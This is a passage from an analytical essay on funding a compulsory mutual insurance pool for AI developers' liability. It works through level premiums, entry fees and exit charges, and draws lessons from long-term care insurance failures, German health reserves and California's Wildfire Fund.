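Suppose a new developer joins at the start of year 7 with a risk one quarter the size of the founders' combined risk. Its expected claims rise from $188 million in year 7 to $517 million in year 10, with a present value of $1,194 million. Covering them in equal payments over those four years costs about $329 million a year. A founder with the same risk pays $159 million a year because it has been paying since year 1.

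If the newcomer also paid $159 million, the founders would in effect be giving it $618 million. Few developers would join early if they could get the founders' price later. Covering a quarter of the risk costs only $25 million in year 1, so a developer that could buy one-year cover elsewhere would save money by doing so until year 7.

The newcomer could pay an entry fee of $618 million and then $159 million a year, or pay $329 million a year and no fee. The two options have the same present value, but a start-up is more likely to manage the second. Either way, the founders have an interest in overcharging the newcomer, because it competes with them. If the founders own the mutual and membership is compulsory, a regulator should approve the price.

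The newcomer might win customers from the founders instead of adding to total use of AI. The mutual's total risk would then stay the same, and the founders would have a larger reserve than their reduced share required. The founders' combined premium could fall from $635 million to about $306 million a year, while the newcomer would still pay $329 million.

The founders would also have to agree on who owns any surplus. After six years without a claim, the fund would hold about $1.7 billion more than its reserve. A newcomer that paid a fee based on the reserve should have no right to that extra money. After a large loss, the same fee would help cover a shortfall that the newcomer did not cause, so the newcomer would have good reason to refuse to pay it.

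### The failure of long-term care insurance

American insurers tried to charge level premiums for long-term care insurance, which covered a new risk with little data and distant claims. This insurance pays for a nursing home, or help at home, when people can no longer look after themselves. The average buyer was between 55 and 60, and people typically claim after 80, so insurers collected premiums for 20 to 25 years while learning little about what the claims would cost. The policies had no surrender value, the part of the reserve that an insurer pays back to a customer who leaves. Insurers expected to keep the money of everyone who dropped out, so they set lower premiums.

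Long-term care insurers set their prices expecting more customers to drop out than actually did. *Long-Term Care Insurance* (Eaton, 2016) combined the pricing assumptions of six insurers. In 2000 the insurers expected 2.8% of their established customers to stop paying each year, and by 2014 they expected only 0.7%. Ignoring deaths, 49% of the original customers would remain after 25 years at a lapse rate of 2.8%, and 84% would remain at 0.7%.

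Customers also lived longer than expected. Fred Andersen, the chief life actuary at Minnesota's Department of Commerce, told Bohn (2026, *Rate Increases for Long-Term Care Insurance*) that the number of policyholders who reached the main ages for claims was often three times what insurers had expected. Some companies acknowledged the problem in the early 2000s, while others took until the early 2010s and then needed larger premium increases.

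Other assumptions were wrong too. According to Eaton, insurers' estimates of claim costs rose by 54% between 2000 and 2014, and the investment return they expected fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. New policies in 2014 cost more than twice as much as in 2000. Eaton also modelled what an insurer could have predicted in 2000 with the information it had then, and found a 40% chance that it would have to raise premiums, by an average of 34%. Insurers actually raised some premiums by 25 to 100% in a single year, repeatedly.

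Penn Treaty, the tenth-largest seller of long-term care insurance, had almost no other business to absorb its losses. *The risks of pricing new insurance products*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper by Mohey-Deen and Rosen, records its decline. In 2008 it had $1.1 billion of assets and $1.3 billion of liabilities. Regulators took control in 2009 and kept it running for eight years. By 2016 the number of policyholders had fallen from 117,000 to 76,000, but liabilities had risen to $4.5 billion and assets had shrunk to $0.5 billion. Saving the company would have required raising premiums by an average of 300%, which regulators refused to allow. A court ordered its liquidation in March 2017.

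A level-premium fund can keep paying current claims for years after it has become unable to cover future ones. Judge Leavitt (2021), in *In Re: Penn Treaty Network America Insurance Company*, notes that in 2010 the company had a cash flow of about $277 million and paid $236 million in claims without selling any assets. Regulators had already found it insolvent by then.

Other insurers and Penn Treaty's customers paid for its failure. By the end of 2018, state guaranty associations, which protect the customers of failed insurers, had charged their member companies $2.047 billion, whether or not those companies had ever sold long-term care cover. Most states capped each customer's benefits at $300,000. States also approved premium increases for the former customers, averaging 42% and reaching 410% in one case.

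Insurers that survived are still raising premiums. In February 2026, Genworth, a large seller of these policies, put the present value of its premium increases and benefit cuts since 2012 at about $34.5 billion. Its long-term care business nevertheless lost $159 million in the last quarter of 2025. Premium increases approved that year averaged 38%, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Genworth Financial taking the offensive after years of LTCi rate struggles*. Regulators often allow much less than insurers want. Continental Casualty asked for a 212.3% increase on some policies and received 32.25%, spread over two years, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Long-Term Care Approved Rates for 2026* (2026).

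The insurers got into trouble because their customers stayed, and the mutual could easily make the same mistake of counting on departures. Suppose it expected a developer with a quarter of the risk to leave after year 6, taking all its risk and forfeiting its share of the reserve. It could then charge the members $569 million a year instead of $635 million. If the developer stayed, the mutual would have to raise the premium to $756 million a year for the last four years. The mutual has too few members to have a lapse rate it can rely on, so it should not lower the premium in the hope that somebody will forfeit money.

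### Refunds and transferable reserves

Massachusetts passed the first non-forfeiture law in 1861, largely because Elizur Wright had campaigned against life insurers keeping the reserves of customers who stopped paying. The law required insurers to use most of a lapsed policy's reserve to extend the customer's cover for a limited time. The state later required them to offer cash.

Cash refunds are fair to departing members but give the others more reason to leave. In the earlier example, developer A would stay if leaving meant losing everything it had paid. If it could take $618 million with it, staying would in effect cost it $1,194 million (the forgone refund plus its remaining premiums) for cover worth $761 million, so it would leave. The other members' premiums would then rise from $159 million to about $199 million each. B and C would gain by taking their own refunds, so full refunds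 would bring back the adverse selection that the level premium had prevented.

Wright's original remedy would suit the mutual better. A departing developer's $618 million could pay for a little over two and a half years of full cover, or for about half its expected claims until the end of year 10. The money would stay available to victims, and a developer short of cash could not get any by leaving. InsuranceNewsNet's *Genworth LTC rate increases helping insurer gain strength* describes similar benefits that long-term care insurers now offer, which let customers keep part of their cover after they stop paying. The mutual should probably limit a departing developer's cover to models released before the departure, since it could no longer inspect newer ones.

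Germany lets some private health insurance customers take part of their reserves to another insurer. Its private health insurers cover nearly nine million people and must build up a reserve for each customer's old age. In 2015 these ageing reserves totalled €189 billion, or about €21,500 per policy. Until 2009, customers who switched insurers lost their whole reserve. Since then they have been able to take up to the amount needed for a standard plan, but people with older contracts had only the first six months of 2009 to use this right.

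Atal, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Exit, Voice or Loyalty?*, followed more than 300,000 customers of one insurer from 2005 to 2011. The reform led to very little extra switching between insurers. Many more customers moved to a different plan with the same insurer, probably because the threat of leaving gave them more bargaining power. Those who switched were also less healthy than those who had switched before the reform. The results come from a single company, but they suggest that transferable reserves need not cause customers to leave in large numbers.

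One reason is that a new insurer can assess an applicant's health again and charge more or refuse. A transferred reserve based on average health is too small for a sick customer, so healthy people find it easiest to move. AI developers could face the same problem if a second fund existed, because it would accept the safest members and turn away the rest. For now, transfers would mainly help a developer moving to a country with its own fund.

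German health insurance shows that a simple level premium can work for a long time. In *German Long-Term Health Insurance*, Atal, Fang and colleagues (2020) argue that the prepaid money discourages healthy customers from leaving, even though they are free to cancel. In the published version (2025), they calculate that customers are at most 4% worse off than under the theoretically best contract. Those customers' costs depend on age and illness, which insurers have studied for generations, so the result is weak evidence about how well anyone could price a level premium for AI.

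### Exit charges and compulsory membership

Keeping a departing developer's share of the reserve is a kind of exit charge, but it is not enough if all the risk stays with the mutual. The developer in the example would also have to pay the missing $576 million. The mutual could demand this payment before releasing a member that wanted to leave or move abroad, but could hardly collect it from a bankrupt one.

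To cover bankruptcy, members would have to provide security while they were still financially healthy. They could place extra money in a locked account, which ties up capital, or pay a bank for a letter of credit, which is the bank's promise to pay if the developer does not. The mutual should also insist on letters of credit that last to the end of the term. If the bank could withdraw after a year, it would do so when the developer began to look weak, which is when the mutual would most need the promise.

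Compulsory membership is the most direct way to stop safer developers from leaving. Germany has required every resident to have health insurance since 2009, and it makes it hard to return from private to public insurance, so people cannot easily switch between them as their health and income change. A similar law for developers would keep the safest members paying, but it would take away their best means of protesting against an unfair premium or a badly run fund, which is to leave. They would therefore need a way to challenge the mutual's estimates of their risk.

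The law could apply to any developer that sells access to its models in the country, wherever it is based. A developer that moved abroad would then have to keep paying or give up its customers in the country. This works while the developer controls access to its models. If it has published the weights, people in the country can use them without buying anything from it, so the threat of losing the market will not make it pay.

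## Who subsidises whom, and what it does to incentives

Developers that cannot leave a mutual will want to know whose losses they are paying for. A member may pay more than its current cost because it is saving for its own later costs, subsidising developers that join later, or subsidising members that take bigger risks. People call all three cross-subsidies, although the first transfers no money to anyone else.

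A single payment can include both saving and subsidy. Suppose that A, the safest of the four members in the earlier example, accounts for 16% of expected cost in every year of the term, and D, the most dangerous, for 36%. With equal shares, each member pays $159 million a year. A's expected cost in year 1 is only $16 million. Another $85 million goes towards its own expected costs in later years, and the remaining $58 million subsidises C and D. If premiums matched risk, A would pay $101 million a year and D $230 million.

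If D caused an accident, A's money would help pay for it in either case. If D has been paying its full $230 million, that is ordinary insurance, not a subsidy. A had the same protection against its own accidents, and paid less because it was less likely to need it.

### How contract terms move money

The size of the premium matters less here than the rules around it:

| Contract term | Who pays for whom |
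|---|---|
| Each member's premium matches its own forecast costs, and a departing member keeps its reserve as paid-up cover | Each member saves for itself |
| Newcomers pay the founders' premium without an entry fee | Early members pay for later ones |
| Newcomers help to refill the fund after a loss | Later members pay for earlier ones |
| All members pay the same, whatever their risk | Safe members pay for risky ones |
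| Departing members forfeit their reserve | Members that leave pay for those that stay |

The timing of premiums also depends on who is committed to the contract. *Insurer Commitment and Dynamic Pricing Pattern*, by Jia and Wu, models competing insurers over two periods. If the insurer is committed to a long contract but customers can leave, the insurer front-loads the premiums. If neither side is committed, insurers charge low premiums in the first period, learn which customers are good risks, and recover the money later because rival insurers know less. Jia and Wu also compared two products from one insurer. They found high early prices for borrowers' accident insurance, where the insurer was committed, and low early prices for group critical illness insurance, where it was not.

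A mutual that developers could join or leave each year might therefore attract founding members with a low first-year premium and charge more afterwards, the opposite of a level premium. Jia and Wu's result depends on competition between insurers, so it applies less to a single compulsory mutual.

### Should early developers pay for later risks?

A founder can reasonably object to paying for a future rival's accidents, but the objection is much weaker if the founder's own decisions cause some of the later losses. Losses can appear long after the decisions that caused them. Trout's example is asbestos, where exposure in the 1950s and 1960s led to enormous lawsuits decades later. By the time such claims arrive, the responsible company may no longer exist, so its premium cannot be raised.

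Suppose a third of the $1,054 million expected cost in year 8 came from models that the founders released in the first three years. The founders would owe $351 million, or $289 million if they paid at the end of year 3. Collecting it early would make them pay for their own models while they still could, so they would not be subsidising anyone.

The fairest rule is probably to charge each developer, founder or latecomer, for the models it released. A looser argument is that the founders are responsible for everything that followed, because they started the race, trained the engineers and showed that the technology worked. But latecomers choose what to release and keep the revenue, and they learn from the founders' accidents and safety research without paying for either. Under this rule, the mutual would need to trace claims to particular models, which will be hard when a customer has combined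 several.

Safe members have a selfish reason to want risky ones insured. According to Ortutay, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus about a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI, even one that its own models did not cause. A careful developer gains if its rival's victims are compensated, but not from making the rival's cover cheap, which would make an incident more likely. Charging D $230 million protects the victims just as well as charging it $159 million.

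Equal treatment is easier to defend when nobody can tell A from D. In the first years the mutual might have no better guide than usage, so members would have to accept some subsidy they could not measure.

### The price of tying up capital

Level premiums and yearly costs have the same present value at 4%, the return on the fund. A developer that could earn more elsewhere would see the level plan as the more expensive one. The figures below are in billions of dollars and cover all the members together:

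| Members' discount rate | Value today of level premiums | Value today of paying each year's cost | Extra cost of the level plan |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4% | 5.15 | 5.15 | 0% |
| 10% | 3.90 | 3.38 | 15% |
| 15% | 3.19 | 2.46 | 30% |
| 25% | 2.27 | 1.40 | 61% |

At 15%, the difference is about $727 million. It arises entirely because members earn 4% on the reserve when they could have earned 15%. They forgo 11% of the reserve each year, or $272 million when it peaks at $2.47 billion.

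The 15% is an assumption, but bond prices give it some support. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) reports that one day in October investors sold bonds issued by CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out computing power for AI, until the yield rose above 15%. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5.30% that day. A frontier developer with plenty of cash may face a much lower rate. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Moving a little of that from one safe investment to another would cost it almost nothing. However, its spending commitments came to about $895 billion, so it may not have spare cash for long.

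Part of a high discount rate reflects the chance that the firm will fail. A developer that might not exist in year 8 cares less about that year's bills because it may never pay them. If this accounted for five of the fifteen percentage points, the level plan would cost about 15% more when discounted at the remaining ten. The rest of the apparent extra cost would be losses that the developer had expected its victims to bear.

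The $727 million buys very little if every member is sure to pay every year's bill, because victims would receive the same compensation anyway. It is most useful if developers run out of money while routine claims continue, for instance because investors have lost interest in AI. In that case, victims at the end of year 6 would have a $2.47 billion fund to claim against instead of nothing. The reserve is poor value as protection against a $20 billion disaster because it could not cover most of the loss.

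Members could also buy letters of credit for the same amount. If the bank charged 2% of the reserve each year, the guarantee would cost about $132 million in present value at a 15% discount rate, and any fee below 11% would be cheaper than paying the cash upfront. But a bank would want collateral from a financially weak developer, which would tie up capital again. Prepayment is therefore worth its price mainly for members that are rich now but may not be later.

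### Level in dollars or level in revenue

A mutual could hold the contribution level as a share of revenue instead of as a sum of money. This sounds gentler, but it may leave no reserve at all. Suppose revenue and expected costs both grow at rate g. If R₁ is the first year's revenue and c₁ the first year's cost, the equivalence principle sets the share at s = c₁/R₁. The contribution in year t is then

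s × R₁(1 + g)ᵗ⁻¹ = c₁(1 + g)ᵗ⁻¹ = cₜ

so members pay exactly that year's expected cost. They have a constant percentage and no savings.

With expected costs growing by 40% a year, a constant share of revenue would produce the following amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Yearly growth in revenue | Contribution in year 1 | Contribution in year 10 | Largest reserve |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 635 | 635 | 2,472 |
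| 20% | 259 | 1,336 | 1,106 |
| 40% | 100 | 2,066 | 0 |
| 60% | 39 | 2,705 | none, with debts of up to 797 |

Prefunding works only if the base on which premiums are charged grows more slowly than the risk. Anthropic's recent growth shows how much a fixed dollar premium can diverge from a fixed share of revenue. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Over that period, a premium of $159 million a year, or about $40 million a quarter, would have fallen from 2.8% of its revenue to 0.23%. If the mutual had instead fixed the share at 2.8%, the quarterly payment would have risen to about $480 million.

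Within a year, the dollar premium amounted to less than one day's revenue. That supports charging a rich developer more, but it does not show that the developer's expected losses grew twelvefold. Revenue can even fall when use rises. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. In a price war, a revenue-based fund would collect less for each task the models performed, even though lower prices would not reduce the damage a task could do.

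One advantage of basing contributions on revenue is that developers pay less in bad years, when a fixed bill might push them into default. The mutual could keep some of that relief and still build a reserve by starting with a high percentage and lowering it on a published schedule. It would then have to forecast revenue as well as losses, and revenue can be hard to forecast. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth, for example, fell from 144% to 47% in one quarter.

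### What a flat payment does to caution

All liability insurance creates some moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage. A level premium adds a timing problem because it stays fixed while expected losses grow. In year 10, a developer with a quarter of the risk has an expected cost of $517 million but pays $159 million. If it must pay the $159 million anyway, an extra product launch or another year of operation appears to cost it nothing.

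Early in the term, the same plan can make managers more aware of future costs. Under yearly pricing, the members together would budget $100 million in year 1, and their managers could leave the later bills to their successors. With a level premium, the members would budget $635 million that year. Whether this changes behaviour depends on whether acting more safely reduces the bill.

Suppose the members could fund safety research that slowed the growth of expected costs from 40% to 30% a year. Under yearly pricing, they would save nothing in year 1, $10 million in year 2, $27 million in year 3 and about $1 billion in year 10. A level premium based on the new forecast would fall immediately from $635 million to $394 million. This is the best incentive argument for levelling, because it rewards safety work long before the accidents it prevents would have happened. But the mutual would have to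 believe a ten-year forecast about research that has only just begun, and every member would have a reason to supply an optimistic one.

Even a crude price for future catastrophes could help, according to Trout, who distinguishes care from activity. A driver's care is how cautiously she drives each mile, and her activity is how many miles she drives. An insurer that knows only a developer's size and line of business cannot reward care, but it can charge more for more activity. Trout thinks competition probably pushes developers to release products faster and more widely than is good for society, and such a charge could discourage this.

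This is a sound answer to people who say that a price must be precise to be useful. It does not justify a flat premium, because the charge has to rise with activity. Such a charge also discourages a harmless translation service as much as a dangerous autonomous agent of the same size. Trout himself criticises funds that collect a fixed tax per barrel of oil, which careful and careless companies pay alike. He expects these funds to compensate victims but not to reduce moral hazard.

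Insurers can also make a developer pay the first part of every loss, refuse cover until it fixes a weakness, or inspect its work. The research on pollution insurance that Trout reviews suggests that these efforts matter most for large accidents. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have made companies less careful, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made them more careful. Having to pay the first $1 billion of any loss would give a developer with Anthropic's cash a simple and strong incentive to be careful.

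### Asking experts to set the price

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government promise to pay for AI disasters that no insurer could cover, and charge developers a mandatory fee for each training run above a certain size. The fee would depend on effective compute, the amount of calculation in the run adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Nuclear operators once paid fees based only on the power output of their plants, which gave them no reason to run a plant more safely after choosing its size.

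A government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do. The probabilities would come from a regular survey of respondents including independent experts and the developers. To encourage honest answers, the agency would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method in which respondents also predict what others will answer. The largest bonuses go to answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If respondents expected 10% of the panel to choose a one-in-1,000 chance and 25% did, those who chose it would earn a bonus.

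The developers would have a reason to understate the danger. Trout suggests raising the bonus until honesty pays better, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Under the second option, a developer could affect only its rivals' fees, and would gain by raising them. Trout would also ensure that most respondents had no stake in the result, fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

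The method is ingenious, but it rewards honesty rather than accuracy. Honest experts could all be wrong about a disaster that has never happened, and no later event would quickly correct them. Answering honestly is also a respondent's best strategy only if they expect most of the others to do the same.

Trout recommends spending the fees on public programmes such as safety research, with extra government money for projects that many developers support. That might prevent accidents, but unlike a level premium, it would build no reserve for victims, who would depend on the government's promise to pay.

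### The case for yearly insurance

In AI Frontiers in July 2026, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed compulsory insurance that would work in nearly the opposite way to a level premium. He thinks multiyear policies are unnecessary. Each policy would cover all of a developer's operations for one year, and the premium would change with the developer's activities. American employers already buy workplace injury insurance this way, paying a premium based on their expected payroll and settling the difference when they know the actual figure.

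Some events would trigger a new assessment before the year was over, including a new frontier training run, the publication of a model's weights, or the discovery of abilities that earlier tests had not covered. Insurers would charge more when they could not tell how dangerous a system was. Weil calls this surcharge a tax on opacity, since a developer could reduce it by letting evaluators see more. Weil would consider the system to be working if a developer had to slow down because it could not afford its premium.

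Yearly pricing gives better incentives than a flat payment for the decisions a developer makes this year, but it builds no reserve for a year when premiums have become unaffordable. Weil also accepts that insurers will barely price in the most extreme disasters, because such a loss would bankrupt them before they had paid most of it. He prefers to address those with other tools, such as punitive damages after a near miss, set high enough to reflect the disaster that nearly happened. Trout had objected that courts would have to guess how closely a small accident was related to a large one, and that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good engineering.

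### A level base with a yearly adjustment

A mutual can combine the two approaches. Each member would pay a level base calculated from its own forecast, and each year the mutual would add or subtract the difference between its newly assessed cost and the forecast:

contribution in year t = P + (aₜ − cₜ)

Here P is the member's level base, cₜ is the cost originally forecast for that year, and aₜ is the cost that inspectors now expect. D's base is $230 million and its forecast cost for year 7 is $273 million. If D released a riskier model and inspectors raised the estimate to $300 million, D would pay $257 million. If D became safer and they lowered the estimate to $250 million, D would pay $207 million.

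The adjustment pays for the whole change in that year's expected cost, so the reserve stays on its original path. To see this, put the new contribution and the new cost into the rule for the reserve:

Vₜ₋₁(1 + i) + P + (aₜ − cₜ) − aₜ = Vₜ₋₁(1 + i) + P − cₜ

The assessed cost cancels out, leaving the original rule. A member bears the full expected cost of a risky decision but still pays for the predictable growth in losses in level instalments.

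Contributions stop being level when the forecast is wrong for every member. If expected costs grew by 60% a year instead of 40%, members' total contribution would be $1.56 billion in year 7 and $5.44 billion in year 10, compared with the promised $635 million. The fund would stay on schedule only because members paid the entire unexpected cost in the year it arose.

The mutual could keep total contributions fixed and adjust only each member's share. If C halved its expected cost in year 7, its payment would fall from $169 million to $97 million, and the other three would make up the difference. A would then pay $117 million instead of $101 million because a rival had become safer. With the total fixed, the mutual would also collect nothing extra if the whole industry became more dangerous, which would weaken the fund's solvency.

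The formula creates a harder problem when a member cuts back. Suppose a developer with a quarter of the risk stopped operating before year 10 and left no risk behind. Its assessed cost would fall from $517 million to zero, and under the formula the mutual would pay it $358 million. Because of this refund, another year of activity costs the developer the full $517 million. But the refund also rewards leaving, which weakens the reserve's incentive for safer members to stay. If contributions could not fall below zero, the developer would save only $159 million by stopping, and the reserve would again shield it from most of the cost of continuing. A mutual cannot use the same money both to keep members in and to charge them fully for staying active. It could make a partial refund, but it would have to decide which problem mattered more.

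### Small entrants and competition

Levelling is hardest on small firms that grow quickly. A start-up with an expected cost of $1 million this year, doubling every year for a decade, would owe a level premium of about $89 million a year. Weil's point that an unaffordable premium should slow a developer down is persuasive when the premium reflects what the developer is doing, but much less so here, because nearly all of the $89 million is for risks the start-up has not yet created and may never create. Its investors probably also demand a higher return than an established developer's, so each dollar in the reserve costs the start-up more.

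Trout would limit compulsory catastrophe cover to the few developers at the frontier. If smaller ones also had to buy it, he suggests the amount could depend on how active they were. His ban on captives would also help smaller rivals, which might find no cover if the largest companies had no reason to join a pool. His 2024 scheme, however, would let a developer train a new frontier model only if it had taken part in the latest survey. With yearly surveys, a company founded just after one might have to wait almost a year.

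The mutual could charge small developers their assessed cost each year and move them to a level base once they passed a threshold. They would then have no reserve and would pay the higher premiums of a late entrant, but they would also have more revenue. The threshold should depend on both a developer's sales and what its models can do, since a small company can publish the weights of a dangerous model.

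A single mutual could also weaken competition over safety. In negligence cases, US courts often compare a company's care with normal practice in its industry. If one developer adopted a much better safeguard, the other members might look careless for not having it, and the mutual would pay for more of their accidents. Trout warns that an insurer covering the whole industry might therefore resist higher standards. He prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The mutual would then save money whenever a safeguard prevented an accident, whichever member had invented it.

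## How real prefunded funds have coped with rising losses

The closest match to the AI mutual is probably a fund that California's electricity companies have paid into since 2019. It has only three members, and any one of them can cause a loss large enough to empty it. Florida's home insurers, Europe's banks and America's coal companies have also had to pay into shared funds, with very different results.

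### Three utilities and a shared fire fund

Power lines have started some of California's most destructive fires, and the state's courts can make a utility pay for the damage even if it was not careless. PG&E, the largest utility, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 because of about $30 billion in claims from fires in 2017 and 2018. That July the state enacted AB 1054, which created the California Wildfire Fund. A utility pays the first $1 billion of each year's fire claims, and the fund reimburses it for the rest while the money lasts.

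The utilities paid $7.5 billion at the start and have since paid $300 million a year between them. They may not pass these contributions on to customers, so shareholders bear them. The accounts published in August by the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), the public body that oversees the fund, imply the following amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Utility | First payment | Yearly payment | Total paid by June 2026 | Received from the fund by June 2026 |
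|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PG&E | 4,815 | 192.6 | 6,163 | 1,134 |
| Southern California Edison | 2,362.5 | 94.5 | 3,024 | 0 |
| San Diego Gas & Electric | 322.5 | 12.9 | 413 | 0 |

Customers also pay a charge on their electricity bills until the start of 2036. It raises about $900 million a year, or about $78 from each of 11.5 million customers. By June 2026, customers had contributed $5.1 billion of the $14.7 billion collected, and they will have paid more than the shareholders if the charge continues until 2036. The state expected customers' and shareholders' contributions together to pay for about $21 billion of claims.

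The customers' contributions are close to a level premium, but the shareholders' are much more front-loaded. By the end of 2024, the utilities had contributed $9.3 billion of their $10.5 billion, compared with $6.3 billion if they had paid in ten equal instalments. Their large first payment served as solvency capital, which the AI mutual in the worked example lacks.

Even so, the fund opened without money from its main contributor, PG&E, which was still bankrupt and paid nothing until July 2020. The state therefore lent the fund $2 billion, which the fund repaid by April 2023. The fund covers only 40% of PG&E's eligible claims from the Kincade fire of October 2019, because the fire broke out before the company had emerged from bankruptcy.

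A utility must repay the fund only if the state's utilities regulator decides, after the utility has settled the claims from a fire, that it did not run its equipment prudently. It then owes the amount the regulator disallows, but the 2019 law caps repayments over any three years at 20% of the shareholders' investment in the utility's power lines and related equipment. The cap does not apply if the utility had no valid safety certificate or showed conscious or wilful disregard for safety.

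The cap makes a utility easier to finance because investors can work out the most they could lose. But once a careless utility's repayments reach the cap, it pays nothing more however much worse the fire gets, so the law creates a judgment-proof problem. In return, the state can refuse to issue the utility a safety certificate. An AI fund with a similar cap would need a credible inspector to issue certificates.

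Nobody yet knows how strict the regulator will be. In November 2025 PG&E applied for a ruling on the Kincade fire and the much larger Dixie fire of 2021. A year later, the California Public Utilities Commission's *New Filings* (2026) listed a proposed decision that would let PG&E recover costs from both fires. If the final decision finds that PG&E acted prudently throughout, the fund will get back none of the $1.13 billion it has paid out.

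### The Eaton fire

On 7 January 2025 a fire broke out in Eaton Canyon, near Los Angeles, during a windstorm. It destroyed more than 9,400 buildings and killed 19 people. Fire officials have concluded that Edison's equipment sparked it, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Equipment Blamed for Deadly Eaton Fire in Los Angeles* (2026).

The fund had $12.2 billion at the time, after five and a half years. It was much better funded than the AI mutual would be, with $4.2 billion after six years without a claim. Yet the fund's chief financial officer told the Council in May 2026 that Eaton could be a terminal event that used up all the fund's money.

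The fund could cover the claims from the fire, but this is uncertain. Estimates of the fire's cost to insurers run from $7 billion, the low end of the range from Moody's risk modellers, to $22.8 billion, the high end of the range from the actuarial firm Milliman. Insurers can try to recover that money from Edison, and the first two to settle accepted an average of 55 cents on the dollar. If the others did the same, insurers' claims would come to between $3.9 billion and $12.5 billion. The fund could cover that from the roughly $19.7 billion of its original capacity left after paying for PG&E's fires. But people with too little insurance, the families of the dead, and public bodies also have claims. Some 30,000 plaintiffs are suing in about 2,000 lawsuits, and Edison told investors in the spring that it could not estimate a range for the total.

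A range this wide eighteen months after the event suggests that an AI fund would be hard to run by its balance sheet. Burned houses are easy to count, and builders can say what a new one costs. The damage from a flawed AI model would be harder to measure because it would be spread over many companies and countries, and some of it would be hard to tell apart from ordinary business losses.

The fund has benefited from slow courts. It starts paying only after a utility has settled its first $1 billion of claims, which took PG&E almost three years for the Dixie fire and more than five for Kincade. Edison had claimed nothing from the fund by the end of June 2026. Customers and shareholders kept contributing and the investments kept earning interest, so the fund's net assets rose from $12.2 billion to $14.1 billion in the eighteen months around and after the worst fire in its history. A mutual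 for AI developers could expect some of the same benefit, because complicated lawsuits take years, but victims would have to wait for their money.

Careful investment helped too. The fund keeps more than three quarters of its money in US government bonds, and in February and March 2025 it sold about $4 billion of investments to have cash ready, making a profit of $15 million. Its investments yield only about 3% a year. As with the AI mutual, the lower return is worth accepting because the fund can sell these assets in the month after a disaster.

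Fairness between members is more contentious. Edison has paid in about $3 billion and may take out several times that, while San Diego Gas & Electric has paid $413 million and claimed nothing. This is how insurance is supposed to work if the contributions reflected each company's risk beforehand. But the members shared one fund, so if a PG&E line had started another huge fire in the summer of 2025, PG&E and Edison would have been competing for the same money. The fund's managers had been trying since 2024 to work out how to divide it.

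### New money that has yet to arrive

The legislature responded in September 2025 by passing SB 254, which closed the original account to fires that started after 19 September and created a second account for later ones, with a nominal capacity of $18 billion. All three utilities have agreed to take part. Any money left in the first account after Eaton will pass to the second.

The second account is empty. Shareholders are due to pay $300 million a year from 2029 to 2045, or $5.1 billion in total. Customers are due to pay $9 billion between 2036 and 2045 by continuing to pay the charge on their bills. The remaining $3.9 billion is a retrospective premium that shareholders would owe only if claims threatened to exhaust the account. At 4% interest, the $14.1 billion of scheduled payments is worth about $8.5 billion today. If a utility started a catastrophic fire this winter, the state would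 have to borrow against customer charges that the account will not start receiving for nine years.

The fund's administrator must activate even this arrangement, and the law lets it do so either because the fund's finances require it or because a utility reports a fire. If it has not done so by the end of 2028, the power lapses and the legislature would have to grant it again. In August the administrator told the Council that it meant to act on the first ground, without waiting for a fire, because arranging bonds in the weeks after a disaster would be slower and more expensive. That reasoning is sound for any fund that counts on borrowing.

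In April 2026, the fund's administrator delivered a study, required by state law, of how long the money would last. It estimated that the fund would need about $36 billion to have a 75% chance of lasting twenty years. Risk & Insurance's *California Faces $36 Billion Price Tag to Build Durable Wildfire Catastrophe Fund* (2026) notes that this is more than double what the 2025 law committed. Even that amount would meet only a modest safety standard, since a 75% chance of lasting twenty years means about a one in 70 chance of failure each year, compared with the one in 200 that European insurers must meet.

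The utilities make more optimistic assumptions in their own accounts. In the spring, PG&E and Edison were still spreading the cost of their contributions over an expected fund life of twenty years, and San Diego Gas & Electric over twenty-five. The companies expect to revisit these accounting assumptions, and Edison said only that it had no new information that would let it change its figure. The Council's annual report for 2026 concludes that the fund is not in its last three years, but the main reason it gives is the new account, through which the legislature has promised the fund more money.

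Getting more than that has proved difficult. In August 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom wanted utilities to pay less to insurers, local governments, corporations and some survivors after a fire (Kuang and Sumagaysay, 2026, *After weeks of pushback, Newsom drops his utility wildfire cost plan*). Lawmakers refused to shift the cost to other people. The two sides settled on a smaller package that would have paid survivors faster and barred bonuses for utility chief executives in years when their companies caused fatal fires. The Assembly let even that package die without a vote on 1 September (Sumagaysay, 2026, *Wildfire liability bill dies without a vote on final day of session*).

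The uncertainty is itself costly. PG&E announced that it would postpone about $2 billion of investment in 2027 to strengthen its finances (Vacar and Rasmus, 2026, *PGE to defer $2B in capital investments after wildfire reforms collapse*). If Edison's credit rating falls to junk, its customers could face hundreds of millions of dollars in additional costs, according to *Edison CEO Warns Wildfire Impasse Risks Higher Customer Bills* (Claims Journal, 2026). By late October, Edison's chief executive was saying that delay into 2027 would have "significant and costly consequences" (DiGangi, 2026, *Lack of wildfire reform is having 'dire and escalating impacts'*). Utility executives have an interest in saying such things during a negotiation, but investors plainly do not think a fund with $14 billion in it solves the problem.

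On the evidence so far, the fund seems to have helped Edison stay in business and pay claims after the Eaton fire, whereas PG&E went bankrupt over its fires. By late June, Edison had paid more than $341 million to people who accepted early settlements. The fund had agreed to advance it money each week once its payments passed $1 billion, so that it would not need to borrow at higher rates. But prefunding only postponed the argument about who pays, which started among all the parties when the money began to look short.

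### Florida's savings, loans and emergency charges

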